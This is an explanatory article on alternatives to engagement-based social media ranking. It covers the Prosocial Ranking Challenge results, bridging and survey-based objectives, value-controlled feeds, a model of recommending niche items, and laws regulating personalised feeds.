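The table gives each ranking's effects compared with the control group. The first two columns are in standard deviations and the others in minutes a day. An asterisk marks results that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the ranking had no effect.

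| Ranking | Polarisation | Good experiences | Facebook | X | Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
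| All five, as published | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

The polarisation index combines how warmly people feel towards each party's voters with how comfortable they would be having friends from each party. All five estimates are negative. The gap between people's warmth towards their own side and towards the other side averaged about 40 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and it fell by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with a long-term rise of about 0.6 points a year, so the change would undo about two and a half years of that rise. But the margin of error runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of about 0.1. The evidence for the combined index is stronger, though the result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the ten main outcomes the researchers had registered.

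The fall in good experiences would remain after that correction. The researchers asked people whether, on each platform, they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly or was bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline. News is often upsetting, and posts that contradict people's expectations can be unpleasant. Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarisation but also made people's reported experiences worse. Subtracting points for toxicity reduced polarisation without a detectable effect on experiences, but the study can't show that it worked better than sorting by bridging alone.

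The study found no significant overall effect on well-being, empathy for the other side, support for political violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. Knowledge of the news didn't improve either, even among people who saw more news. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. In short weekly surveys inside the feed, the rankings made no detectable difference to whether people said reading the platform left them angry, sad or disgusted, though few people answered. Stray and colleagues have left the toxicity of the posts people saw to a companion study, so these results are more about how a new objective affects people than about the content it selects.

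### What the new rankings cost in time

In the browser that the researchers tracked, participants spent roughly 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 2 on Reddit. Relative to those figures, the ranking that subtracted points for toxicity cut time on Facebook by about 7% and on Reddit by about 12%, but raised time on X by about 16%. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking doesn't always maximise the time people spend, so some changes could be good for both the public and the company.

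The published estimates of overall time spent under all five rankings are almost identical to those for the two bridging rankings alone, which suggests a mistake in one set. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a gain of only 0.13 minutes on X, and losses of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit. Time spent on X clearly increased under two of the rankings, but making a feed more civil doesn't generally have that effect.

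The extension also worked only in a desktop browser. If people who disliked their new feed switched to their phones, this would have appeared in the data as less time on the platform, and a switch from phone to desktop would have appeared as more. Participants' phones still showed the ordinary ranking, which probably weakened any effect on their attitudes. As in other experiments on viewers, creators had no reason to adapt.

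### Approval from both sides

Diverse Approval is a form of bridging-based ranking, which rewards posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. The simplest method is to score each post by its approval rate in whichever group likes it less, so pleasing one side by insulting the other doesn't raise a post's score. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of post A, and 45% of each approve of post B. If the groups are the same size, A has the higher average approval, at 50% to B's 45%. But B ranks first under this method because its score is 45% and A's is only 10%.

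Some evidence suggests that this selects better posts. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 Facebook study which found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality. Twitter used a similar rule to choose which readers' notes to attach to misleading posts, and its researchers found that people rated the chosen notes as more helpful.

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, though, Diverse Approval had no clear effect on polarisation and cut time on X by about 17%. This was a rather weak test of the idea, because the ratings came from a language model rather than from actual Republicans and Democrats. The model estimated how an average member of each party would rate a post from 1 to 5, and a post needed at least 3 from both. The researchers didn't systematically check those estimates. A platform could instead use real reactions from people who usually disagree.

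Even a perfect system for promoting posts that both sides of a divide approve of could give a low rank to an accurate report of one party's wrongdoing, because that party may never approve of it. The results also depend on which divide the platform chooses, since a post that both Democrats and Republicans approve of could still insult a religious minority.

### Predicted survey answers

A platform can also add predicted survey answers to the score. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes this for Facebook's short videos. Every day the company asks randomly chosen viewers how well the video they have just seen matches their interests, from 1 to 5. A small model learns to predict whether an answer will be favourable, largely from the engagement predictions the main model already makes. Its output becomes another term in the score, which gives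 a modest boost to videos with a high predicted match and lowers the others.

Viewers said that 48% of the videos picked out by Meta's earlier rules of thumb matched their interests, compared with 63% for the new model. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.8%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, so asking people what they wanted had no apparent downside. But violations of Facebook's content rules fell by only 0.34%. Matching people's interests is different from improving quality, since a viewer could truthfully say that a video mocking their opponents matches their interests.

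*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports gains in both satisfaction and watch time from a similar method on a short-video platform. But that test lasted only seven days, whereas YouTube's change to tabloid videos took up to three months to show its eventual effect on watch time.

The wording of the survey question matters. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared three questions in 18 countries, with between 58,000 and 77,000 answers to each. One asked about interests, another asked whether the video was worth the viewer's time, and the third asked how likely people were to return to the platform for more posts like this. The third best predicted whether they came back the next day. The researchers, who work at Meta, reported that engagement and retention rose and low-quality content fell when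 the ranking also used predicted answers to that question.

This is better evidence than existed in 2024, when Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that survey answers help retention. It also shows how using a survey can lead a company back to its old objective. A company that chooses its question by how well the answers predict visits will favour posts that bring people back for any reason. Someone who can't stop watching gossip, for example, might honestly answer "very likely".

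### Few answers, and ways to game them

Most people ignore surveys. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes an academic news service that kept its weekly surveys short and still got very few responses. Platforms therefore depend on models that predict the answers. If predicted and real answers have a correlation of only 0.2, as one company reported, and both follow a normal distribution, the model picks the post a viewer would rate higher in about 56% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Even so, if the model ranked 1,000 posts, the viewer's real rating of the top one would on average be about 0.65 standard deviations above the mean.

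Surveys of randomly chosen users are harder for organised groups to manipulate than likes or reports, because nobody can volunteer to answer. But creators could still learn which styles earn good ratings, as they did with comments. Companies can also pick a question to get the result they want. Cunningham and colleagues report that, according to former Facebook employees, the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation. A company can then use an innocuous question to justify a more controversial decision to show certain posts to fewer people.

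### Quality scores and political posts

A platform can change the objective without asking viewers anything by adding a quality score to the engagement score. The quality score may come from paid raters, software trained on their judgements, or a fixed rule, such as one based on how much traffic a website receives. In the earlier example, the harbour photograph and the sneer had engagement scores of 0.04 and 0.115. Suppose their quality scores are 0.8 and 0.3. If quality has a weight of 0.1, the sneer still ranks higher, with 0.145 to the photograph's 0.12. If the weight is 0.2, the photograph ranks higher, with 0.20 to the sneer's 0.175. Many platforms already do something like this, and the long tests at Facebook and YouTube suggest that a small early loss of engagement can turn into a gain.

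Platforms can also remove the terms that cause the most trouble. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise the scores of political posts, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If the sneer counts as political and loses its reply term, its score drops from 0.115 to 0.015, well below the photograph's. Cunningham and colleagues give no measurements of the change's effect on real feeds, but they do report a related Facebook test from 2020, which added predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts. Views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days. Two other platforms at their workshop also ranked political and health posts differently from other posts.

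A quality score can become a poor target too. Stray and colleagues planned to reward nuance but dropped their nuance score after finding that it mostly detected long comments, so a platform using it would have rewarded creators for length.

### Feeds ranked by chosen values

Instead of deciding what is good for everyone, a platform could let each person decide. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a feed that people control with 19 sliders, one for each of the general values that Epstein and colleagues used in their audit of X. A language model scores how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the person sets a weight for each between −1 and 1. The post's score is

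score = sum over values of weight × expression

If Ana gives caring a weight of 1 and power a weight of −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for power gets 4 − 1 = 3 points.

The researchers tested whether people could tell such a feed from X's own. They showed 141 people pairs of unlabelled feeds built from their own "For You" posts and asked which one contained more of a particular value. People chose correctly 76.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves and recognised the resulting feed 63.4% of the time. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed in 72.6% of trials, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more.

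For the 47 people who could use all 19 sliders, changing the objective produced an order almost unrelated to X's. The average rank correlation was 0.06, so about 53% of pairs of posts were in the same order in both. X's version expressed personal values such as pleasure and novelty (excitement and change) much more strongly than social ones. There was no chronological feed for comparison, so this could reflect what people post as well as how X ranks it.

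The experiments measured whether people recognised their feeds, but not whether they would use those feeds for longer or be happier with them. A feed ranked without regard to predicted engagement might bore people within a week. The trial partly avoided that risk because X had already selected all the posts.

### Controls that people forget

Few people adjust their feeds when they can. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of users use any ranking control apart from following accounts. Defaults make a large difference. When users of Meta's platforms had to choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden.

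The few responses can still be valuable because they sometimes contradict engagement. Meta found cases where people liked a post and then asked to see less of the same kind. Facebook gets about 200 positive reactions for every negative one, but Cunningham and colleagues report that adding predicted dislikes to the ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut "viral inflammatory content" by 8% to 10%. Some people report or hide posts to reduce their opponents' reach, so platforms limit the influence of these signals.

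Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried to make controls harder to forget in *Compass*. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts lets people state what they want more of or want to avoid, and asks short questions while they scroll. For example, if someone dislikes a video after watching several about games, it suggests avoiding games. When fewer than 6% of the videos over 48 hours match something the person wants, the extension searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab. YouTube's objective stays the same, but its algorithm learns from behaviour that fits the person's stated wishes. The extension also inserts and removes videos directly.

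Over ten days, eight people used this system and seven used a version that they had to manage themselves. Videos that people had asked to see made up 49.3% of the feed in the first group and 20.3% in the second. People in the first group refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, while the second group did so only once in total. One person in the second group forgot that the controls existed. Despite the interruptions, people found both versions about equally easy to use.

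The trial had 15 paid participants, recruited mostly through personal contacts, so it is weak evidence of how a large platform's users would respond, though it is good evidence that reminders get people to use controls. The system did not significantly change how much unwanted content people saw. Its large initial advantage also narrowed over the sessions as the other group's feeds improved.

### Niche posts beside popular ones

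All of these methods need some extra measure of what people value. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, ask whether a platform could serve people better without one. In their model, it recommends two items on each visit. A popular item has a base value of 1 to everyone. A niche item is worth (1 − p)/p to a small fraction p of users and −1 to the rest, so its average value is zero. The user can also ignore both items, which has a base value of zero. Random variation changes these values on each visit, and the user picks whichever is then highest. If the two items have base values a and b, a standard assumption about that variation gives

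chance of engagement = (e^a + e^b) / (1 + e^a + e^b)

expected utility = ln(1 + e^a + e^b)

Suppose 1% of users are fans of the niche, so it is worth 99 to them.

| Items shown | User | Chance of engagement | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two popular | Anyone | 84.5% | 1.86 |
| One popular, one niche | Not a fan | 75.5% | 1.41 |
| One popular, one niche | Fan | almost 100% | 99 |

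Besbes and colleagues propose first showing each user one niche item and one popular one, then switching to two popular items once the user seems less likely to be a fan of the niche than at the start. Fans almost always pick the niche item, so the platform can switch the first time a user doesn't. Someone who isn't a fan has a 9% chance of picking it anyway, and so sees about 1.1 mixed pairs on average. The platform loses engagement only on those first visits, and fans benefit on every visit.

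How much the platform loses depends on how far ahead it plans. The discount factor δ is the weight it gives the next visit relative to the present one, so a δ of 0.99 amounts to planning over about 100 visits. The table compares the mixed strategy with always showing two popular items, as p approaches zero.

| δ | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
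| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

If p is small enough, showing only popular items maximises engagement, so a platform with that objective would never find out who the fans are. This conflict is narrow, however, because by the same formulas, with a δ of 0.99, the mixed strategy also produces more engagement once more than about 0.6% of users are fans.

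The gain in utility goes entirely to the fans, while the other 99% are slightly worse off. The average rises by half only because the model makes fans' enjoyment greater the rarer fans are. Besbes and colleagues also simulated a wider range of tastes on platforms that didn't know these values. In many cases, a trial period with mixed items still raised utility substantially, with little loss of engagement.

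The model also assumes that people choose what is best for them. If someone clicks on a niche item because it shows a tempting feud, the platform will treat the clicks as evidence of a real interest, just as it would for a neglected hobby. Trying unusual items can correct a feed's neglect of minority tastes, but it can't show whether people value an item or are only tempted by it.

### Who decides what is better

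Asking people what they want can produce a feed that reinforces the views they already hold. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by readers' stated preferences, the feed became less partisan mostly because it left out posts from readers' political opponents. Sliders that let people choose which values shape their feed carry a similar risk, since people tended to set them to match the values they already held. Ranking posts by approval across groups avoids this by counting the other side's judgement, but users then no longer have the final say over their own feeds.

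Whoever designs a quality score decides which posts rank higher. A score that penalises moral outrage demotes posts by bullies, but also posts by people with good reason to be outraged. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point out that platforms have removed posts in which members of minorities quoted the abuse they had received, because moderators mistook them for hate speech. They also warn that a company or government could use value-based ranking to impose its own values on everyone. Engagement ranking doesn't avoid this problem, because someone at the company still chooses how much a reply counts relative to a like.

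Companies may also avoid rankings that threaten their income. Jason Burton and his colleagues suggest in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* that regulation may be necessary for this reason. The laws passed so far mostly limit personalised feeds without prescribing another objective. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. A federal appeals court let most of the law stand in September 2025. As passed, it also requires platforms to check users' ages from January 2027. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, contains a similar ban, which takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises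 the rules she proposed in September 2025. A chronological feed of followed accounts would generally satisfy all three laws, but such feeds have sometimes contained a larger share of untrustworthy posts than the ranked feeds they replaced.
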